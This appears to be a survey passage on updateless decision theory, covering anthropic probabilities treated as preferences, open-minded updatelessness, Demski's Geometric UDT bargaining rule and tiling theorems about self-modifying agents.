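Kosoy, Christiano and DiGiovanni all think that an agent that can still easily bind itself has reason to do so. They disagree about an agent that failed to bind itself or never had the chance. *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* similarly argues that an agent should commit to one box beforehand if it can, and otherwise take both. It may also matter how unified the agent is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* notes that inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns. A person with indexical values is only partly fragmented, since they keep most of their concerns but change whom they favour.

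### Anthropic probabilities as preferences

DiGiovanni treats beliefs about one's place in the world as ordinary beliefs, whereas UDT does not use them. Dai observed that UDT in general "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". In Armstrong's coupon example, people who agreed about the coin still paid different prices because their utility functions differed.

One contributor to an early discussion complained that this mostly avoided the problem. A person who goes through many copying experiments will remember some outcomes more often than others, and the contributor thought there must be a fact about which frequencies to expect.

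Dai answered with a case in which the remembered frequencies are a poor guide to action. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a person labelled A, and all three guess whether they are A before seeing their labels. The experimenter then copies each of the three again and gives a piece of cake to the new copy of anyone who guessed correctly. Only the original A survives the round. The survivor remembers being A every time, but guessing "not A" earns two pieces of cake per round instead of one. The contributor objected that killing observers to change the frequency was cheating. Of everyone who saw a label, only a third were A. But using the frequencies then requires first deciding whom to count.

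*UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a 2018 LessWrong post, took up the possibility of learning. A simple case shows how an agent could act as though it had learned these probabilities without ever updating. In each round, a machine replaces a person with three successors, one in a red room and two in blue rooms. Theory E gives all three successors equal weight, while theory C gives the two colours equal weight, so the person in the red room counts for one half and each person in a blue room for one quarter. The agent has a fixed utility function that gives each theory half the weight.

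After 60 rounds, one successor remembers 20 red rooms and 40 blue ones. Theory E gives that successor a weight of (1/3)⁶⁰, and theory C gives a weight of (1/2)²⁰ × (1/4)⁴⁰. The first weight is about 30 times the second, so when the agent decides what someone with this record should do, it acts as though E were about 30 times as likely as C. Another successor remembers 30 rooms of each colour and acts as though C were about 34 times as likely as E. Both have learned from experience, and which of them matters more depends on the weights the agent started with.

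In 2023, Dai said he knew of no good reason to reject the idea that anthropic views are preferences, but he was not sure it was the right approach. Calling them preferences doesn't solve the problem unless someone can also show which preferences are right, or that none is more correct than another. He thought treating them as preferences might make a full solution harder, because people have a poor record of solving ethical problems.

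## Letting the prior change without fully updating, 2023 to 2026

The successors in the red and blue rooms acted as though they had learned something, but the weights they started with never changed. An updateless agent learns in this way only if it starts with a sensible prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the agent keeps using it to choose policies, whatever it later finds out.

Cole Wyeth made this complaint in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), after a week of conversations with people who work on updatelessness. A Bayesian agent that updates also starts with mistaken beliefs, but Wyeth thought that such agents would eventually agree if their priors were reasonable. Updateless agents do not converge in this way, and the researchers he spoke to disagreed about how early an agent's prior should be. On the strictest view, the agent should honour commitments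 it would have made before it existed, in case somebody read its code before deciding to build it. It would then have to choose using only what pure reasoning can establish. Wyeth thought that being updateless about mathematics made this much worse, and he would not build a robot that way, because an agent that was once wrong about mathematics could follow a bad strategy forever.

Wyeth suggested that an ordinary EDT agent might do about as well if it could modify itself. Such an agent uses everything it knows to choose a policy for its later decisions, then rewrites itself to follow that policy. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem provided it saw the problem coming, a condition Wyeth considered fair. But an agent that can rewrite itself from its first moment will choose its policy when it knows almost nothing, which is the same difficulty. Wyeth hoped that the agent would need to do a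 lot of mathematics before concluding that it should rewrite itself. He also accepted that one modification might lead to another until nobody could understand the resulting policy.

### One coin, week after week

Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, illustrated the trouble using a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega tossed a coin only once and it landed heads, so Omega will ask the agent for $10 every week from now on. If it had landed tails, Omega would have paid the agent $100 in every week in which the agent would have given up the $10.

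By the prior, each week's payment is worth the same $45. If the agent values each week's money at 99% of the previous week's, a policy of paying forever is worth

$45 / (1 − 0.99) = $4,500,

and a policy of stopping after any number of weeks is worth less. A UDT agent therefore never stops. By the hundredth week it has handed over $1,000. Demski suspected that many people who would happily pay once would feel foolish by then, and more so if the coin were a digit of pi.

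A strange prior can also stop a UDT agent from paying at all. Suppose the prior gives a 50% chance of being born on Earth, where Omega operates, and a 50% chance of being born in Lizard World, where lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy is to refuse Omega. As with No-mega, the agent refuses if the reward is large enough (here, above $45), even after it sees that it is on Earth. Demski concluded more generally that agents need broad priors to learn what world they are in, and that a broad prior gives some weight to many worlds like Lizard World. When people say that UDT pays in the counterfactual mugging, they assume that the agent already believes the description of the puzzle and has nothing else in its prior that would change the answer.

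Demski proposed a property called eventual learning to make the complaint precise. Let p₀ be the prior, and let pₙ be the probabilities the agent would have after updating on everything up to time n. An agent has this property if at time t it follows UDT with pₘ in place of p₀, where m = f(t) and f grows without limit. Suppose an agent's prior lags ten weeks behind its observations. In the repeated mugging, it pays for ten weeks and refuses from the eleventh, when its prior first includes the result of the toss. Ignoring the discount, this policy was worth $450 before the toss. If Omega tosses a fresh coin every week, the same agent pays every time, because the prior it uses to choose never includes the latest result.

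Before the toss, however, this agent would prefer to bind itself to keep paying, so it is not reflectively consistent. Omega can also get around the lag by showing the agent a coin now and asking for the money three months later. Someone has to choose the lag, just as someone had to choose how long an agent should calculate under policy selection. Demski used eventual learning to show that UDT can refuse to learn. He did not endorse it as a requirement of rationality, and he left open whether some rich prior would let an ordinary UDT agent learn while still paying in muggings.

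### Discovering a new possibility

A year earlier, in July 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, had described a narrower way for a prior to change. They worried that a commitment race might push early AI systems to become updateless before those systems had thought of everything that mattered. An agent is unaware of a hypothesis if it has never conceived of it. Its prior then leaves the hypothesis out, whereas it would give some probability to a hypothesis the agent was only uncertain about.

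They called an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan when it becomes aware of something new. This can leave it without guidance, for example if it learns that a rule forbids the action it planned. An open-minded agent instead works out what prior, by its current judgment, it should have started with if it had known of the new possibility. It then follows whichever policy consistent with its past actions is best under that revised prior.

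Their example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice's policy and responds to it in his own interest. Alice gets 0 if she goes straight and he swerves, −1 if she swerves while he goes straight, and −10 if they crash. She expects him to foresee her policy and swerve if she is committed to going straight, so her best policy is to go straight whatever he does. He goes straight instead, and it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers go straight no matter what anyone else does.

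Let c be the probability she now thinks she should have given to such reckless drivers before the game. As in the earlier game with fixed and adaptable drivers, her best policy depends on c. Always going straight is worth −10c and swerving when he goes straight is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above one tenth. If she had no reason to favour either kind and set c at one half, going straight would be worth −5 and she would swerve, while a closed-minded Alice would crash.

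Seeing the other car brings the hypothesis of a reckless driver to Alice's mind, but she does not count it as evidence for that hypothesis when she revises her prior. A driver who predicts her accurately would have swerved, so an updateful Alice who had planned to go straight would conclude that she had met a reckless driver, and would swerve. An open-minded Alice who thinks that c should have been 5% compares −0.5 with −1, goes straight and crashes. Similarly, an open-minded agent in the counterfactual mugging does not revise its prior when the coin lands heads, because it had already considered both sides of the coin.

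Macé and colleagues left open how the agent should set the revised prior. It might treat all hypotheses alike, favour simple ones, or consider how evolution would have shaped the drivers it could meet. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses. For example, an agent that gave two hypotheses 60% and 40%, and now gives a new one 50%, would reduce the old ones to 30% and 20%. Philosophers have objected that a new idea may be a reason to favour one old hypothesis over another.

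An agent might also discover a better principle for setting priors without thinking of any new hypothesis. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a coauthor of the 2023 post recalled that the original idea had allowed for both kinds of discovery and called the second "philosophy". The 2023 post mostly left the second kind to future work.

An opponent can exploit an agent that revises its prior when it thinks of new possibilities. Suppose the other driver is an ordinary predictor who knows that Alice will swerve if she ever thinks of reckless drivers. He goes straight to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. She could prevent this by ignoring any new possibility that would let opponents exploit her, but in this game she would then always go straight, which is the worse policy by her revised prior. Macé and colleagues preferred the policy that is best by the revised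 prior, even though opponents can sometimes exploit it.

They also asked when an open-minded agent would want to close its mind. It might do so to save computation, or because it expects further reflection to lead it to beliefs it does not now accept. It might also do so because other agents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which makes the policy a more effective commitment. This last reason brings back the commitment race, since an agent gains by closing its mind before its rivals do.

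### Demski's defence

Demski's 2024 defence allows other changes besides adding new hypotheses. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* entry, which he last edited in May 2026, applies the term to any proposal that lets some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

Demski wrote part of the defence as a conversation with an orthodox Bayesian, who points out that a UDT agent departs from what looks best in its present situation only when its prior gives it a good reason. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior is good. The Bayesian replies that an agent must trust its own prior, because it is the most accurate description of the world the agent can give. Demski thinks this holds only when the agent compares its prior with beliefs it can write out in full. For example, Alice may expect Bob's beliefs, or her own beliefs next year, to be more accurate than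 her current ones without knowing what they are.

A Bayesian can reply that Alice could treat her future beliefs as one more observation and choose in advance how to respond to each set of beliefs she might come to hold. But a description of all those possible sets may be too large to fit inside her present beliefs, so she may have to wait until her beliefs change before deciding how to respond.

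Demski's best argument supposes that people know exactly what humans value and can build a UDT agent to pursue it, and only need to give it a prior. The Bayesian wants to use humanity's own prior, but nobody can write that prior down. Suppose there are two candidates, and the agent will be able to find out which is right. If it is updateless about this question, it will choose using an even mixture of the two, and the result may be catastrophic according to the correct prior. Both parties to the conversation agree that the agent should learn which prior is correct and use it. Demski then points out that people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

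This is a good reason for a person not to lock in today's prior, but it leaves open which discoveries count as learning about the correct prior and which are ordinary evidence. Demski acknowledged that he had only given reasons to think some such condition exists. He also conceded that an agent that updates may have an incentive to make itself updateless. He replied that nobody had yet proved that UDT agents would not modify themselves, and that an agent with a crude, broad prior would probably do so out of ignorance.

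### Bargaining between hypotheses

Scott Garrabrant and Diffractor had each suggested to Demski that an agent might choose its policy as though its hypotheses were bargaining with one another. His first illustration limits the repeated mugging to five visits. The agent starts with $50 and chooses how often to pay so as to maximise the product of what it ends up with on heads and on tails. (Demski's amounts were ten times larger, with a prize of $10,000 for each payment.)

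| Payments | Money on tails | Money on heads | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $50 | 2,500 |
| 1 | $150 | $40 | 6,000 |
| 2 | $250 | $30 | 7,500 |
| 3 | $350 | $20 | 7,000 |
| 4 | $450 | $10 | 4,500 |
| 5 | $550 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops. The calculation assumes that both sides would have nothing if they failed to agree. This assumption favors the bargain, because without an agreement the heads side would keep its $50. The heads side only loses by paying, and Demski noted that the tails side has nothing to offer it in return.

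In November 2025, he replaced this sketch with a definite rule in *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025). The motivating example is a superintelligent AI built by people who value either puppies or rainbows. The prior gives each possibility 50%, and the AI can find out which is true within three seconds. Filling its universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, and filling it with the wrong one is worth nothing. Finding out and then making what people value has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. A UDT agent therefore finds out, just as an updateful one would.

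The answer changes if people who value rainbows want them just as much in the universe where people value puppies, and people who value puppies want them just as much in the rainbow universe. Demski called such values "nosy neighbours" and credited the idea to Diffractor.

| Policy | Worth if people value puppies | Worth if people value rainbows | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
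| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 90 | 100 | 95 |
| Make the opposite | 90 | 100 | 95 |

A UDT agent now makes rainbows everywhere, even when it knows that the people who built it love puppies. Geometric UDT prevents this by comparing each policy with πᵦ, the policy an updateful agent would follow:

π∗ = argmax over π of ∏ᵢ [ E(u | Hᵢ, π) − E(u | Hᵢ, πᵦ) ]

Here Hᵢ is one of the hypotheses that make up the prior, and each bracket is the gain over the updateful policy if Hᵢ is true. The agent multiplies these gains together (∏), as in the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, πᵦ is "make what people value", which scores 0 × 0 = 0. Always making rainbows scores (−90) × 100 = −9,000, so the agent rejects it. Making the opposite of what people value also scores 0, so it ties with πᵦ.

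In the counterfactual mugging, the rule's recommendation depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. Suppose heads and tails are separate hypotheses. Compared with the updateful policy of refusing, paying gains −$10 on heads and $100 on tails. The product is −1,000, so the agent refuses. If there is also a second mugging with the sides reversed, where the agent is asked to pay on tails and collects on heads, then paying in both gains $90 under each hypothesis. The product is 8,100, so the agent pays. But if a single hypothesis, "the coin is fair", covers both sides, the only factor is the expected gain of $45, and the agent pays in the ordinary mugging as well.

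Demski offered a variant that raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's probability, so the result depends less on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. In a later essay he suggested that this division could represent the agent's uncertainty about what it cares about. An agent with no such uncertainty has only one hypothesis and is fully updateless, while an agent is fully updateful if every fact might bear on what it cares about. An agent could then decline to pay Omega because it wants money in the real world, and the coin's result settles which world that is. This is close to Christiano's account of updating as a change in what one wants, although Demski had not worked out the details.

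The rule does not guarantee a policy that is optimal by the agent's honest prior. In the second puppies example, the agent accepts an expected value of 95 when it could have had 100. Its choice is optimal by a different prior, which Demski called the fair prior. Here the fair prior assigns puppies a probability of 10/19 instead of one half, which makes all four policies tie.

A commenter thought the UDT agent was right to make only rainbows. If neither kind of person minds which universe the puppies or rainbows are in, the agent gains nothing by finding out which universe it is in, and rainbows are easier to make. Demski agreed, if the even odds express how much people care about each thing. If they express ignorance of people's true values, he thought it better to choose a policy that is good by those values whatever they turn out to be. Geometric UDT guarantees only that it does no worse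 than the updateful policy by anyone's true values. Someone who truly values rainbows gets 100 from it, but would have got 200 from the rainbows-only policy it rejects.

Hypotheses that are exact opposites cause more serious trouble. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so the best that both can do is gain nothing. Their zero gains make the whole product zero, and the agent no longer prefers the pair of muggings that would have left everyone else $90 better off. Demski expected machine learning to produce many such opposites and suggested protecting only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses chosen to include human values. Another commenter pointed out that two losses also multiply to a positive number. A policy that left both hypotheses 10 worse off would score 100, so the rule must also require that no hypothesis loses.

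### Whether a UDT agent would leave itself alone

When Demski defended open-mindedness in August 2024, he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT. Later that year, in *Seeking Collaborators*, he was recruiting people to help prove one. He and his colleagues published the first results in March 2025.

In their model, some actions modify the agent by forcing particular entries into its policy. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified, such as a robot pretending to solder its own circuits. They construct the effective policy, eff(π), from any policy π by replacing each self-modifying action with its twin and writing in the entries the action would have forced, repeating until no modifications remain. eff(π) behaves exactly as π would have.

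The theorem for UDT 1.1 assumes that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Any self-modifying policy π has the same effective policy as eff(π), so the two are equally good. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification and is also available to the agent, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It can still be indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out a pointless modification.

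Demski and colleagues did not find this very satisfying, because a UDT 1.1 agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so no earlier self has to trust a later one. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff had argued in 2013 that a tiling result should cover an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and must trust the successor on more general grounds.

UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, is a better model of this, but an agent using it sometimes has good reason to modify itself. For example, the agent that presses the red button twice would strictly prefer an action that pressed the green button and also modified the agent to press green next time.

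The second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the agent coordinates with itself. This means that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged individually, must be at least as good as the agent's own action on the same observation. Suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action on some observation. Its effective policy is exactly as good as its actual one, so by the assumption the harmless twin must be at least as good as the modification, which contradicts the preference. The authors disliked this proof as well, because the agent's trust in itself rests entirely on an assumption that its own decisions are good.

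Their third theorem makes the agent reason about its later choice. It limits each modification to a single entry in the policy, and treats modifying oneself as equivalent to pretending to do so when the later self would take the forced action anyway. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, without knowing what that self will do. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A modification is worth no more than the best possible pair of a present action (without modification) and a later action.
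2. The agent expects at least as much from learning that its later self will choose its part of the best pair as from learning what that pair is.
3. The action that UDT 1.0 would choose later, judged on its own, is also the later part of the best pair.
4. The agent is already certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, so being told this changes nothing.

Some action without modification is therefore at least as good as any modification.

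The second step is the weak one because it almost breaks the principle that an agent need not foresee its successor's choices. The agent must in effect know, or overestimate, what those choices are worth, which Demski and colleagues compared to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to relax this requirement by letting the agent misjudge their value, provided that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The third step still assumes away the difficulty with the buttons, and the limit of one entry per modification excludes most of the ways an agent might really rewrite itself.

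### Agents that are still calculating

All three theorems concern agents that can evaluate their own expectations, which no agent with limited time can do perfectly. Demski and colleagues proposed to start from logical inductors, whose early beliefs can be almost anything. An agent that kept acting on those beliefs would act arbitrarily, which was Wyeth's objection. Demski and colleagues wanted an agent that behaves as though it had updated whenever that is advantageous.

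A mugging with a biased coin shows when the agent should update. Every bias is equally likely, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the one that counts. In one version, Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent should then estimate the chance of heads from them and pay if the estimate is below 10/11. Ten heads in a row would bring the estimate to 11/12, so it should refuse. In the other version, Omega rewards the agent according to how likely it was to pay across all the practice tosses it might have seen. The agent should then pay regardless of which tosses it saw. As in the earlier mugging with two correlated bits, the agent should update on whatever Omega holds fixed.

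Applying this to mathematics requires a definition of what counts as an observation when an agent only thinks for longer. Demski and colleagues defined the observation as the full set of the agent's current beliefs, so a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs the agent might reach. But a sentence that lists all of a logical inductor's current probabilities is far longer than any sentence the inductor has yet assigned a probability.

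Sam Eisenstat proposed a remedy in unpublished work. His modified inductor also assigns probabilities to its own prices tomorrow, and today's price of every sentence must equal the probability-weighted average of tomorrow's possible prices. For example, if the price of "this digit of pi is odd" is equally likely to be 90% or 10% tomorrow, it must be 50% today. Each day's change in prices then counts as an ordinary update on an observation. However, the condition is too easy to satisfy, because an inductor that is certain its prices will never change also meets it, yet learns nothing in the intended sense.

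Demski and colleagues conjectured, without a proof, that a few more conditions would let UDT 1.0 work in this setting. One is that expectations add up properly. Another, suggested by Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its instances, however long they are. Soto and Demski's earlier framework had produced a version of UDT for such agents, but that version was not very good, and the framework did not lead to a tiling theorem.

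The next paper, *Communication & Trust*, came out of a conference at Carnegie Mellon University where Demski presented this work. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes*, abramdemski (2025) recalled that Garrabrant had suggested improving the theorems by letting instances of a UDT agent communicate. Communication would help with the button problem because an agent that could tell its later self "press green" would not need to rewire it. The paper was written in 2025 for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of AI alignment. In his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski called it an incremental improvement.

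On the *Abram Demski* page of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, Demski later reported giving less priority to perfecting decision theory, including the attempt to combine UDT with learning. He now models trust between agents that do update. In his model, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second.
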